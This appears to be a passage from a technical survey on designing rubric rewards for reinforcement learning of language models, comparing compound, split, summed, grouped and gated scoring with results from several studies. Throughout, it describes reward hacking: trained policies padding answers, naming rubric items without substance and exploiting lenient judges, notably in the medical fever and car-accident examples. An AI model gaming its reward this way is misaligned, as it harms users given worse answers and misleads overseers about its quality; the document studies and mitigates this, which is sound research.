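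In one variation of this test, the judge first checked broad groups of items, then checked individual items only in groups where it suspected a problem. Accuracy fell in all six combinations of judge and type of edit, by 7.5 points in one case and by about 2 points or less in the others, because the judge never looked more closely at violations it missed at the group level. In a second variation, the judge checked every item and also saw which broader requirement each item belonged to. Accuracy rose in all six combinations, by 0.5 to 4.3 points. Separating items can apparently remove useful context, and showing the judge the broader requirement can restore some of it without merging the items.

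Qian and colleagues also built a method that writes rubrics by repeated splitting and chooses among the candidates partly by how they score sample responses. It had the best preference accuracy on five of six test sets. In training, it brought Qwen3-4B to 38.9 on HealthBench, compared with 38.1 for both the untrained model and a policy trained on rubrics that a model had written in one step. The gain is under one point, the same 7-billion-parameter judge supplied both the reward and the benchmark score, and nobody checked how much of the credit the judge gave the policy was deserved.

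No published training run seems to vary only whether an item tests one thing or several. The closest is a run in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* that kept the wording of every item but had the judge give one verdict on several items together. This helped in medicine but did little in science, where the researchers think the joined text overburdened the judge. The run also changed how the policy earned credit, because a response now had to meet every item in a group to earn any credit for it. A clean comparison would train the same starting model twice on the same requirements with the same total weight, using compound items in one run and single-requirement items in the other. Reference judges could then check how much of the credit in each run was deserved.

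### When splitting strengthens the incentive

Without such an experiment, we can at least use arithmetic on item B to estimate what to expect. Let $w$ be the weight of a compound item with two requirements, and let $f$ be the chance that the judge wrongly passes a response that meets only one of them. We assume for now that the judge always passes a response that meets both and makes no mistakes on atomic items.

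Under the compound item, a half answer earns $fw$ on average, and adding the missing half gains $(1-f)w$. If the designer splits the item into two worth $w/2$ each, the half answer earns $w/2$ and adding the other half gains another $w/2$, whatever the value of $f$. Item B is worth 2 points, which gives these averages:

| | Compound, f = 0.1 | Compound, f = 0.6 | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| A half answer earns | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1 |
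| Adding the missing half gains | 1.8 | 0.8 | 1 |

Splitting gives the policy a stronger incentive to finish the answer only if $w/2 > (1-f)w$, or $f > 1/2$. When the judge is accurate, splitting weakens that incentive. For example, with $w = 2$ and $f = 0.1$, splitting cuts the gain for finishing from 1.8 points to 1 and makes the reward for the fragment five times as large.

The threshold is higher for items with more requirements. If a response meets all but one of an item's $k$ requirements, splitting the item into $k$ equal parts strengthens the incentive to meet the last one only when $f > 1 - 1/k$, where $f$ is the fraction of such responses that the judge passes when the item is whole. For an item that requires four symptoms, the judge would have to pass more than three quarters of the responses that give only three.

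The threshold also rises if the judge makes mistakes on atomic items. Let $g$ be the chance that the judge wrongly passes an atomic item whose requirement is missing. Adding the second half then gains only $(1-g)w/2$ under the split version, so splitting helps only if $f > (1+g)/2$. With $g = 0.2$, $f$ must exceed 0.6.

None of these studies reports $f$. The 36% figure from Mahmoud and colleagues is not $f$, because it is a share of the judge's mistakes and leaves out the half answers that the judge correctly failed. A designer could estimate $f$ with a check that Mehta and colleagues use when writing items. The item's writer edits a passing response so that the correct verdict changes, then confirms that the judge's verdict changes too. For compound items, the designer would delete one half of what the item requires from each passing response and count how often the judge still passes it.

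Whether an item should test one thing or several probably depends on the judge. Shan and Shao cite recent work suggesting that smaller judges may need more precise rubrics, while larger judges can use coarser ones. An estimate of $f$ made before training may also be too low. If a judge's mistakes are as repeatable as the verdicts in SWE Atlas, a half answer with the right wording will pass nearly every time, and training can make that wording more common. $f$ could therefore start well below one half and end up above it.

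Splitting can help even when the judge is accurate, because GRPO can't reinforce the full answer until the policy has found it. At $f = 0.1$, going from nothing to half an answer gains 0.2 points under the compound version of B and 1 point under the split version. If the policy almost never asks for both temperature and symptoms, the compound item gives nearly every response the same low credit. Mehta and colleagues rely on this advantage of fine-grained credit in their training, where each prompt has 10 to 40 items. A response that satisfies 28 of 30 items earns clearly more than one that satisfies 15, although neither satisfies all 30.

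### Overlap, cost and long lists

The calculation for item B assumed that the designer divides the original weight between the two new items. Some common schemes don't do this. Gunjal and colleagues gave every essential item a weight of 1.0, so splitting one in two would double the total weight of its content. In their instruction-following training, Mehta and colleagues used the fraction of items satisfied as the reward. Under that scheme, splitting one of ten items in two raises its content's share of the reward from 1/10 to 2/11.

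Splitting can also produce overlapping items, so that a response earns credit twice for one feature. In one example, Shen and colleagues' method expanded the rubric for a sales email about website speed, which was supposed to be "as short as possible", from 7 items to 30. Two consecutive items both reward telling the reader that a faster site improves search rankings, even though the method has a filter meant to remove any new item that shares at least 70% of its meaning with an existing one.

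The longer rubric also conflicts with the request. The original list limited the email to 100 words. The final list has only a vaguer item about concise language, and other items reward an analogy, case studies, statistics and a description of the technical methods. A policy trained on this rubric would score higher by writing a long email.

Designers can measure overlap before training. Dhole and Agichtein define redundancy as the share of item pairs whose similarity exceeds a chosen threshold $\tau$:

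$$\text{Redundancy}=\frac{\text{number of item pairs with similarity above }\tau}{n(n-1)/2}$$

where $n$ is the number of items. The measure depends heavily on how one scores similarity, and it can't tell whether two similar items would make a policy repeat itself.

Shen and colleagues instead correct for overlap through the weights. They estimate the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the items' verdicts across responses and set the weights in proportion to $\Sigma^{-1/2}\mathbf{1}$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. This keeps a group of items whose verdicts usually agree from dominating the score. In their own tests with GPT-4o, this weighting raised preference accuracy on JudgeBench by 3.3 points over equal weights. Qian and colleagues applied the same weighting to a fixed set of items and verdicts. Compared with weights that a model had assigned by importance, it lowered accuracy by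 1.0 point with one judge and raised it by 0.3 with the other. Removing duplicate items therefore seems safer than relying on weights to cancel them out.

Longer lists also take more compute to grade. If the judge checks each item in a separate call and the policy writes eight responses per prompt, going from 7 items to 20 raises the number of calls per prompt from 56 to 160. Grading the whole list in one call avoids most of the extra compute, and Mahmoud and colleagues found that it barely changed the judge's agreement with medical experts.

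*Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared rubrics of different sizes in otherwise identical training. Models trained with the smallest rubrics, generated with a setting of 5 to 8 constraints, scored 70.2 on ResearchQA, a test of answers to research questions, and 84.0 on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. With the largest rubrics, set to 40 to 50 constraints, the ResearchQA score was higher, at 71.9, but the MMLU score was lower, at 79.8. ResearchQA scores didn't rise steadily with rubric size, since a setting of 15 to 25 constraints gave only 62.2. The experiment is only weak evidence about splitting items, because these are benchmark scores, not direct measures of reward hacking, and because the larger rubrics added new requirements instead of dividing the same ones more finely.

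Long lists are a particular problem when many items are easy, because a policy can earn credit by adding text that takes little skill to write. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) tested a reward that uses methods from exam statistics to account for each item's difficulty. The median response was shorter than with ordinary GRPO in all 12 combinations of dataset and policy, and the average reduction ranged from 10.6% to 47.9% depending on the policy. This fits the idea that easy items encourage padding, although shorter responses can still earn credit they don't deserve.

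### Checking separately, paying together

A rubric can have the judge check the parts of an item separately but award points only for the whole item. For item B, the judge can give separate verdicts on temperature and symptoms, and the program that computes the reward can award the 2 points only if both verdicts are positive. A half answer then earns $gw$ on average, and adding the missing half gains $(1-g)w$.

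Suppose a judge has $f = 0.6$ on the compound item and $g = 0.2$ on each atomic one. Finishing the answer gains 0.8 points under either the compound item or the split version. It gains 1.6 points if the judge checks each requirement separately but awards the points only when all of them pass. The advantage over the compound item comes entirely from the judge being more accurate on single requirements, so it would disappear if $g$ were as high as $f$.

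If item B earns credit only when both halves pass, wrongly failing either half does more harm. A judge that fails each satisfied half 5% of the time, independently, will deny a complete answer all its credit for item B in almost 10% of cases. The first half alone also earns little credit, so this rule works best once the policy already writes the complete answer in some of its attempts.

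## What happens when separately scored items are added up?

Even when a judge grades every item correctly, a weighted sum lets a response miss one item and make up the points on others. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measures how much harm this does in training. It is the closest thing so far to a controlled test of rubric structure, because the researchers trained policies on the same prompts with the same optimizer, and several runs differed only in how the judge turned identically worded items into a reward.

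### What a sum pays for

Let $p_i$ be the probability that the policy satisfies item $i$. When all weights are positive, the expected reward under a weighted sum, and its derivative, are

$$\mathbb{E}[R]=\frac{w_1p_1+\dots+w_mp_m}{W^{+}},\qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i}=\frac{w_i}{W^{+}}$$

The derivative is constant, so a given increase in an item's probability adds the same expected reward whether the item is hard or easy, and whether the rest of the response is good or useless. In the fever rubric, making the referral (item A) ten percentage points more likely adds 0.1 × 5/12, or about 0.04, to the expected reward. Making each of the five pieces of minor advice ten points more likely adds the same total. Deciding whether a baby needs urgent care takes clinical reasoning that a small model doesn't reliably have, but after pretraining it needs almost no further training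 to give advice about light clothing. Targeting the easiest items is therefore the rational way to raise the reward. This argument is about the objective and doesn't prove what the training algorithm will do.

Real medical rubrics contain items that are even easier to satisfy. One training prompt comes from a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, and its rubric has 32 items with a total weight of 233. A response earns 10 points for listing urgent warning signs and 8 for stating that the pain followed a car accident, which the patient has just said.

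A designer can estimate the size of the loophole from the weights alone. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) defines "failure score retention" as the largest share of the score that a response can keep after failing exactly one core item. A panel of experts decides which items are core. If A is the only core item in the fever rubric, the figure is 7/12, or 58%. The measure can't show how likely a policy is to learn to exploit the loophole, because it doesn't account for how easy the other items are to satisfy.

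*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) makes the related argument that a sum ignores dependencies between items. If the fever rubric had an item for telling the parent what to bring to the emergency department, a response could earn its points without telling the parent to go there. The paper's proposed method records such dependencies in a graph for each prompt and computes the reward from the graph.

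### Higher coverage, worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical prompts for 300 steps, with Doubao-mini as the training judge. It ran each main setting with three random seeds. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which took no part in the training, then scored the policies on coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the ordinary HealthBench score, and appropriateness is the score on the held-out physician-consensus items.

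Training with the weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The average response grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. For the larger Qwen3-8B, appropriateness fell by even more, from 62.5 to 29.5. Most of the drop came early. In repeated 4B runs with regular checkpoints, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps, so stopping there would still have lowered appropriateness by about 20 points.

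The trained policy replied to the message "My baby has a fever" with 10,890 characters and failed both physician items for the case. One requires an emergency referral that isn't so wordy or indirect that it distracts the parent from seeking care. The other requires the response to ask for the missing context or give guidance for the likely scenarios. More advice doesn't help meet either requirement, which fits Mahmoud and colleagues' finding that judges without a rubric prefer the untrained model's answers.

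### Grouping the items

The proposed remedy, ProRubric, divides the items into a few conjunctive groups, each covering one phase of a medical consultation. With $K$ groups, the reward is

$$R_{\text{group}}=\frac{v_1z_1+v_2z_2+\dots+v_Kz_K}{v_1+v_2+\dots+v_K}$$

Here $v_k$ is the combined weight of the items in group $k$, ignoring minus signs. To get $z_k$, multiply the verdicts on those items, counting each as 1 if the response complies and 0 if not. Complying with a penalty item means avoiding the bad behaviour. If $p_i$ is now the probability of complying with item $i$ in group $k$, and these probabilities are independent, then

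$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{group}}]}{\partial p_i}=\frac{v_k}{v_1+\dots+v_K}\,Q_i$$

Here $Q_i$ is the product of the probabilities for the group's other items, so the expected gain from satisfying an item is now proportional to the chance that the rest of its group is satisfied. Suppose the five pieces of minor advice in the fever rubric form one group worth 5 of the 12 points, leaving the aspirin item aside. If the policy gives each piece 30% of the time, including one of them raises the expected score by 5/12 × 0.3⁴, or 0.003, compared with 0.083 under the sum. The gain is small because the other four pieces are rarely all present. If the policy gives each piece 90% of the time, the gain is 0.27, more than three times the gain under the sum.

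By the same formula, grouping can weaken the incentive to meet an essential item. If A and B form a group worth 7 points, meeting A raises the expected score by 7/12 × $p_B$. This exceeds the 5/12 it adds when the items are summed only if $p_B$ is above 5/7, or 71%. A policy that seldom asks for the temperature and other symptoms would therefore gain less from making the referral than it would under the sum. This makes it risky to group an essential item with harder but less important ones. In practice, items in one response tend to be met or missed together, so these figures are only approximate.

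ProRubric also rewrites the items. Before training, DeepSeek-V4-Pro sorts each prompt's items into two to five groups and turns each group into a short paragraph. The paragraph ends with a failure clause, a condition that makes the whole group fail whatever else the response contains. The 32 items for the car accident became four groups:

| Group | Weight | Examples of what makes it fail |
|---|---|---|
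| Recognizing an emergency | 59 | No advice to get urgent medical evaluation |
| Possible causes | 118 | Only harmless explanations, or a definite diagnosis |
| Expected examinations and tests | 36 | No mention of CT imaging for both regions |
| Clear communication | 20 | Unexplained jargon |

The rewriting could change what the rubric requires, so the researchers also tested grouping without rewriting. In that variant, the judge saw each group's original items word for word, with an instruction that all of them must hold. Another variant used holistic scoring with the original list.

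| Reward in medical training (Qwen3-4B) | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Same items, grouped word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same items, holistic score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
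| ProRubric with graded judgments | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |

Grouping the original items recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness lost by summing the item scores, and holistic scoring recovered 10.7. Neither variant changed the items' wording, so better items can't explain the gains. The size of the gain from grouping is uncertain, since it ranged from 3.5 to 14.5 points across the three seeds. The gain also appeared in the larger model, where appropriateness was 29.5 with summed scores, about 41 with the original items grouped, 45.8 with ProRubric and 47.6 with holistic scoring.

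In all the successful variants, no item earns points on its own. Requiring every item to hold doesn't seem to make the difference, since holistic scoring has no such rule and ProRubric worked about as well when the judge rated each group from 0 to 3 as when it gave a binary verdict.

These variants also change what the judge does. In the grouped runs, the judge gave one verdict per group, whereas the formula implies that a program multiplies separate verdicts. A judge asked about several requirements at once may detect padding that it would ignore when judging each item separately. The study shows that separate scoring with a sum did worse in medicine, but not how much of the harm came from adding up the verdicts rather than from judging items separately. A run in which the judge checked items separately and a program multiplied the verdicts would help distinguish the two.

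With the single-group variant, all eight responses to about two thirds of training prompts received the same reward, so those prompts gave GRPO no training signal. The variant scored as high as ProRubric on appropriateness but 1.5 points lower on coverage.

Removing failure clauses lowered appropriateness in all three seeds, by 0.9 to 4.0 points. The researchers removed only sentences that matched certain phrases, so some failure clauses remained and the full effect may be larger. Unlike the grouping itself, the clauses add new requirements, such as not delaying urgent care.

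### Other explanations for the decline

Halving the length limit for responses raised appropriateness by only about one point. Length alone therefore can't explain the advantage of ProRubric, whose answers were longer than those produced under the halved limit. But the shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so length may have contributed to the original decline.

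For the reweighted run, the researchers tripled the weight of the 13.5% of items tagged as critical. They gave formatting items and duplicates zero weight, and items about needless tests a slightly negative weight. Appropriateness was no better than with the original weights.

They also penalized the policy for moving away from the untrained model. With the strongest penalty, the policy trained on the sum kept 49.3 points of appropriateness but barely learned anything, gaining only 1.8 points of coverage. A weaker penalty worked better with ProRubric, giving appropriateness of 48.0 and coverage of 30.5, compared with 27.9 and 27.7 for the sum. Under the strongest penalty, ProRubric led by 4.3 points of appropriateness, short of the 5-point minimum the researchers had set in advance.

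A run without reinforcement learning suggests that the data did not cause the problem. When the policy was trained to imitate RubricHub's published answers, each of which had the highest rubric score of six, its appropriateness rose to 66.3, well above any reinforcement learning run in the study. However, imitation lowered its score on MedQA, a medical exam benchmark, by 5.7 points.

The choice of rubric items also matters. The researchers added one fixed item to every rubric, requiring the response to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. They gave it the weight of an average ProRubric group. When item scores were summed, this raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as grouping the original items did. Appropriateness also rose from 36.8 to 43.1 with ProRubric and from 36.7 to 44.1 with holistic scoring. Part of the gain comes from training on what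 the test measures, because the new item is close to the physician items. The results still indicate that compensation and missing items both contributed to the decline, and that fixing both helps more than fixing either alone.

### How far to trust the scores

No clinician scored the trained policies. On a set of responses that physicians had labelled, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's agreement with physicians was 0.62 on a balanced F1 scale, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. This supports the measure as a whole, but other judges gave quite different absolute scores to the trained policies:

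| Judge of appropriateness | Untrained | Weighted sum | Grouped word for word | Holistic | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.1 | 26.0 | 34.9 | 36.7 | 36.8 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 33.7 | 14.4 | 22.4 | 21.6 | 20.3 |
| Doubao-lite | 78.0 | 69.8 | 73.9 | 77.8 | 75.9 |

All three judges ranked the weighted sum last, but they ranked the alternatives differently. GPT-5.6-luna scored the rewritten groups slightly lower than the original items grouped without rewording. The evidence for replacing the sum is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular alternative.

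The size of the measured decline also depends on the judge. Training with the sum lowered the score by 28.1 points under DeepSeek-V4-Pro but by 8.2 under Doubao-lite, which belongs to the same model family as the training judge. Doubao-lite scored the untrained model about 24 points higher than DeepSeek-V4-Pro did, and this gap grew to 44 points after training with the sum. With the grouped, holistic and ProRubric rewards, it was still 39 to 41 points. If the gap reflects credit that only models in the training judge's family would give, changing the structure removed little of it. The study didn't measure an exploitation rate on the training items, so it offers better evidence of less harmful answers than of a judge that makes fewer mistakes.

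Results were also mixed when judges compared the models head-to-head without a rubric. Among pairs with a clear winner, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model to ProRubric's policy 33.1% of the time, and GPT-5.6-luna did so 80.2% of the time. Both judges preferred the untrained model less often against ProRubric's policy than against the policy trained on the summed score.

### Measuring the incentive before training

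The researchers also tested the rewards without training a model. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how each edit changed the reward on a 100-point scale.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Grouped word for word | Holistic | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name something the rubric asks for, without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +1.4 | +2.2 |
| Name only the general topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −1.7 | −3.8 |
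| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −4.5 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

Paraphrasing shifted every reward by about a point, so differences of that size mean little. The reward for merely naming something largely disappears when items no longer earn points separately. Failure clauses penalize the needless test, but holistic scoring penalizes it nearly as much without them. This supports the idea that a judge who rates the answer as a whole notices more.

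Deleting the key recommendation barely changes the score under any of the rewards. Under the sum, the deletion affects only one or a few of about thirty items. Under grouping, the formula suggests that the deletion has little effect because an answer that already fails the relevant group can't lose more credit there. Grouping therefore did more to stop rewarding fragments than to protect the most important advice, so there is still a case for gates on essential items.

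ProRubric also leaves an incentive to write more. On the 35 medical prompts where the researchers could compare additions of similar size, appending substantive material raised the reward by 41 points under the sum and 49 under ProRubric. ProRubric still adds credit across groups, so a response earns more points by completing more of them. In the car accident example, a response that fails to recognize the emergency but completes the other three groups earns 174 of 233 points, or 75%. This may be why answers from the model trained with ProRubric grew to three times their original length and remained less appropriate than the untrained model's.

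Testing a rubric on a fixed set of responses can miss such problems. When Qian and colleagues recombined fixed verdicts, arranging the items in a hierarchy helped no more consistently than changing their weights, but those responses had not been optimized to exploit the sum. A more relevant test is to edit answers in the ways a policy might learn to change them.

### Science, dialogue and writing

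To compare domains, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 200 responses from each on the same four criteria: answering the main request first, adapting to the user, avoiding redundancy, and separating supported claims from uncertain ones. The table shows how much each policy's average score changed from the untrained model's, and two results of the editing test under the sum.

| Domain | Change after training with the sum | Change after ProRubric | Reward for naming something | Reward for adding substance |
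|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | +7.3 | +22.7 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | −0.8 | +10.8 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | +2.4 | +17.9 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | +1.3 | +18.9 |

The largest decline was in medicine, where naming something earned the most points. In science, items require things like a derivation, and naming the right concept usually earns nothing. The policy had to write real content to gain points in science, but it wrote more than the question needed. An additive reward evidently doesn't harm every task, since writing improved under the same kind of sum even though adding material earned almost as many points as in medicine. The researchers have no firm explanation for this improvement.

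The science result depends heavily on how much redundancy should count. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the policy trained on the sum to the untrained model in 262 of 300 pairs. But the trained policy's preferred answers passed the redundancy criterion at most 1% of the time, compared with 35% to 42% for the untrained model's preferred answers. When comparing whole answers, the judge seems to have given more weight to the extra completeness than to the added length. The fixed criteria don't allow that trade-off, because redundancy counts for a quarter of the score.

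Changing only the aggregation helped less in science. Grouping the original items, scoring them holistically, or rewriting them one by one recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric recovered 7.5. The dialogue results were more like those in medicine, with holistic scoring coming close to ProRubric. The rubrics also differ across domains. Science has 7.5 items per question and some negative weights, while the others have 27 to 32 positive items, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the subject from that of the number of items and their weights.

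Across seven benchmarks, the 4B model averaged 46.9 after training with ProRubric and 45.6 after training with the sum. The 8B model averaged 52.2 with ProRubric and 50.4 with the sum. MedQA is more informative than the average because it involves no rubric. The 4B model scored 65.2 on MedQA before training, 65.1 after training with ProRubric and 62.6 after training with the sum. On ResearchQA, where the goal is broad coverage, the sum did better at both model sizes.

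### All-or-nothing rewards for following instructions

If one group contains every item, only a response that satisfies the whole rubric earns a reward. He, Li and colleagues (*AdvancedIF*, 2025) tested this rule at Meta by training Llama 4 Maverick to follow complex instructions. They compared it with a reward equal to the fraction of items satisfied and with a hybrid that averages the two rewards. The table gives the percentage of test prompts on which the response satisfied every item.

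| Reward | Complex single request | Instructions from earlier turns | System instructions | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| All-or-nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Hybrid | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 55.7 |
| Fraction satisfied | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |

Stricter rewards seem to work better on the reported averages, but the pattern does not hold in every category. The fraction reward had the highest score by eight points on instructions from earlier turns, but fell well below the untrained model on complex single requests. The hybrid's three category scores average 52.8, not the reported 55.7, so its ranking between the other two rewards may be an error.

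A more basic objection is that the benchmark uses the same all-or-nothing rule as the winning reward. Suppose every rubric has ten items. One policy satisfies nine of them in every response, and another satisfies all ten in half its responses and five in the rest. The first policy satisfies 90% of items and the second 75%, but the benchmark gives them 0% and 50%. He et al. acknowledge that the winning reward matches the way the benchmark scores responses. The benchmark is a reasonable measure, since a user who gives ten instructions may want all ten followed, but a low score on it can't show that a policy rewarded for the fraction of items it satisfied was hacking that reward.

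*Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) helps to test the objection because it reports AdvancedIF results under both scoring rules, for three smaller policies.

| Policy | Every item satisfied: trained on fractions | Every item satisfied: all-or-nothing | Share of items: trained on fractions | Share of items: all-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 46.0 | 47.3 | 79.8 | 79.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.9 | 32.1 | 72.0 | 72.3 |
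| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.3 | 35.3 | 73.5 | 73.5 |

The choice of reward made little difference under either rule, and the small differences didn't all favor the same reward. The large gap He and colleagues found may be specific to their model or judge. On IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check, the Llama policy scored much lower with the fraction reward, at 68.2 compared with 76.2. Its training with that reward had become unstable. The researchers suspect that the reward was ambiguous, since two responses can satisfy entirely different items and still earn the same fraction.

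### When partial credit holds a policy back

Adding up item scores can teach a policy to satisfy only some of the items, even when every item is scored correctly. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on prompts with two added constraints, such as starting the response with a verb, and checked them with fixed rules. One reward gave half a point for each constraint met, and the other gave one point only if both were met. When the untrained policy satisfied one constraint much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward taught both. When the untrained policy satisfied the two about equally often, both rewards tended to work.

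Their theory explains how this happens. In a simplified model of training, the score that determines a response's probability grows at a rate of

$$\pi(y)\,\bigl(r(y)-V\bigr)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the current probability of response $y$, $r(y)$ is its reward and $V$ is the average reward. Suppose a half answer has probability 0.30 and reward 0.5, a full answer has probability 0.01 and reward 1, and everything else earns nothing. The average reward is then 0.16. The half answer's score grows at 0.30 × 0.34, or 0.102, and the full answer's at 0.01 × 0.84, or 0.008. The half answer gains about twelve times as fast simply because the policy produces it more often. If half answers earn nothing, their score falls and only the full answer's rises.

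Shang and colleagues prove that rewarding a mediocre response can cause an arbitrarily long delay if the best response is rare enough at the start. The result assumes a single prompt and exact gradients, and similarity between the two responses can reduce the delay. In some of their experiments, the policy learned both constraints quickly with partial credit and failed with the all-or-nothing reward, so a low starting probability isn't enough to predict which reward will work.

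*Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) makes the case for partial credit. Early in training, when almost no response satisfies everything, a sum can still rank bad, partial and nearly complete answers. Adding up many verdicts also averages out independent mistakes by the judge. If each verdict has the same error variance, the error variance of the score is proportional to

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i^2}{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}$$

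For the seven positive items in the fever rubric, this is 34/144, which is like averaging about four equally weighted verdicts. If A and B form one group and the minor advice another, it is 74/144, which is like averaging about two. But mistakes in the same direction don't average out, and Mahmoud and colleagues found that weak judges' mistakes were mostly lenient.

A designer can also keep the strict rule and make success more common. In *Replay Failures as Successes*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) take responses that satisfy only some of an instruction's constraints and delete the unmet constraints from the instruction. The response then fully satisfies the shorter instruction and receives a reward of 1, while the original pair stays in the training data as a failure. The policy can therefore learn from its partial successes without being rewarded for a partial answer to the full request.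 In the fever case, though, deleting the referral requirement would reward the answer that a parent should not receive, so the method suits optional constraints better than essential ones.

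## Should essential items weigh more, or should they gate the reward?

In the fever rubric, the referral to urgent care (item A) is worth 5 points and the other positive items add up to 7. A response that contains only the referral scores 5/12, while one that contains everything except the referral scores 7/12. For A to outweigh the other items combined, it has to be worth more than 7 points. At 8 points, the same two responses would score 8/15 and 7/15.

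If a rubric has several essential items, each one has to outweigh all the non-essential items together:

$$w_e>\sum_{i\ \text{non-essential}} w_i$$

Only one item in a rubric can weigh more than all the others combined, so when several items are essential, passing one can still make up for failing another. In long rubrics, even one item would need far more weight than designers use to outweigh the rest. In the 32-item rubric for the car accident, the item on urgent warning signs is worth 10 points but would need more than 223.

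A heavy weight also makes the score noisier, because the judge's independent mistakes average out less. With A at 5 points, they average out about as well as they would over four equally weighted verdicts. With A at 10 points, a single verdict decides more than half of the score, so they average out only as well as they would over fewer than three.

Even a weight far above the threshold has no effect when every response in the group misses the item. If no response tells the parent to get urgent care, A adds nothing to any score, and a larger weight only shrinks all the scores by the same factor. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels the shrinkage. The response with the most pieces of minor advice therefore gets the same advantage whether A is worth 5 points or 500. A gate would give every response a reward of zero, and the policy would learn nothing from the group.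 So heavy weights and gates differ most when the policy rarely satisfies the essential item.

### Fixed weights and importance labels

Gunjal and colleagues gave essential items weights well below the threshold in their experiments. In their average medical rubric, each essential item is worth 1.0, and the non-essential items total about 3.2. One of their prompts is about how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should get in the first four hours. Its seven-item rubric lists the safe dose, about 150 milliequivalents, as essential. With the training weights, a response that satisfies the other six items but never gives a dose scores 4.3/5.3, or 81%. A response that gives only the correct dose scores 19%.

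Gunjal and colleagues compared this weighted sum with holistic scoring, in which the judge sees the importance labels and decides how much each should count. Holistic scoring did better overall, and they suggest that fixed weights may be brittle. Holistic scoring also beat a baseline in which the judge rated answers from 1 to 10 without a rubric, by up to a relative 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The test has no rubric, so that gain can't come from skill at earning rubric credit.

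In further runs, they trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| Reward in training | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Rating without a rubric | 23.9 |
| Rating by comparison with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Holistic score, physicians' rubrics | 34.8 |
| Holistic score, model-written rubrics | 35.9 |
| *Separate comparison of rubric contents:* | |
| All items | 37.2 |
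| No pitfall items | 37.2 |
| No importance labels | 38.8 |
| Essential items only | 34.9 |

Removing the importance labels raised the score by 1.6 points, and removing the pitfall items didn't change it. Gunjal and colleagues consider these differences minimal, and suspect that models write poor pitfall items because they can't predict which mistakes a policy will make. The two runs with complete model-written rubrics scored 35.9 and 37.2, although they seem to have used nearly the same setup, so the 1.6-point gain could easily be noise.

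The comparison also can't show whether the labels protected essential content. HealthBench adds up points from essential and optional items alike, so a policy trained only on essential items loses points for the optional details it never learned to include. A policy that swapped essential content for optional details might lose little. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used a measure better suited to detecting that swap, and tripling the weights of critical items made no difference there either.

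### Credit only for correct answers

The clearest test of a gate comes from questions with a known answer. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LongTraceRL*, trained models to answer questions that require following a chain of facts through up to 128,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. Each question has its own rubric, a list of the people, places and things along the chain. The rubric score is the share of these names that appear in the response, divided by the highest share in the group. If $b$ is this score, the reward is

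$$r=\begin{cases}0.7+0.3\,b & \text{if the final answer is correct}\\ 0 & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

Without the gate, a wrong answer still earns $0.3\,b$. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B-Thinking on five tests of reasoning over long texts.

| Test | Untrained | No rubric, correctness only | Rubric credit for all answers | Rubric credit for correct answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
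| AA-LCR | 33.2 | 34.0 | 37.0 | 41.8 |
| MRCR | 36.2 | 38.9 | 40.5 | 45.8 |
| Frames | 76.7 | 76.1 | 79.5 | 79.5 |
| LongBench v2 | 41.7 | 40.7 | 45.5 | 44.1 |
| LongReason | 78.5 | 78.7 | 83.1 | 83.8 |
| Average | 53.3 | 53.7 | 57.1 | 59.0 |

The gate raised the average by 1.9 points, almost entirely through AA-LCR and MRCR. The rubric itself contributed more, adding 3.4 points over a reward for correctness alone, even without the gate. The rubric's share of the reward mattered about as much as the gate. With the gate in place, raising that share from 0.3 to 0.5 brought the average back down to 57.1.

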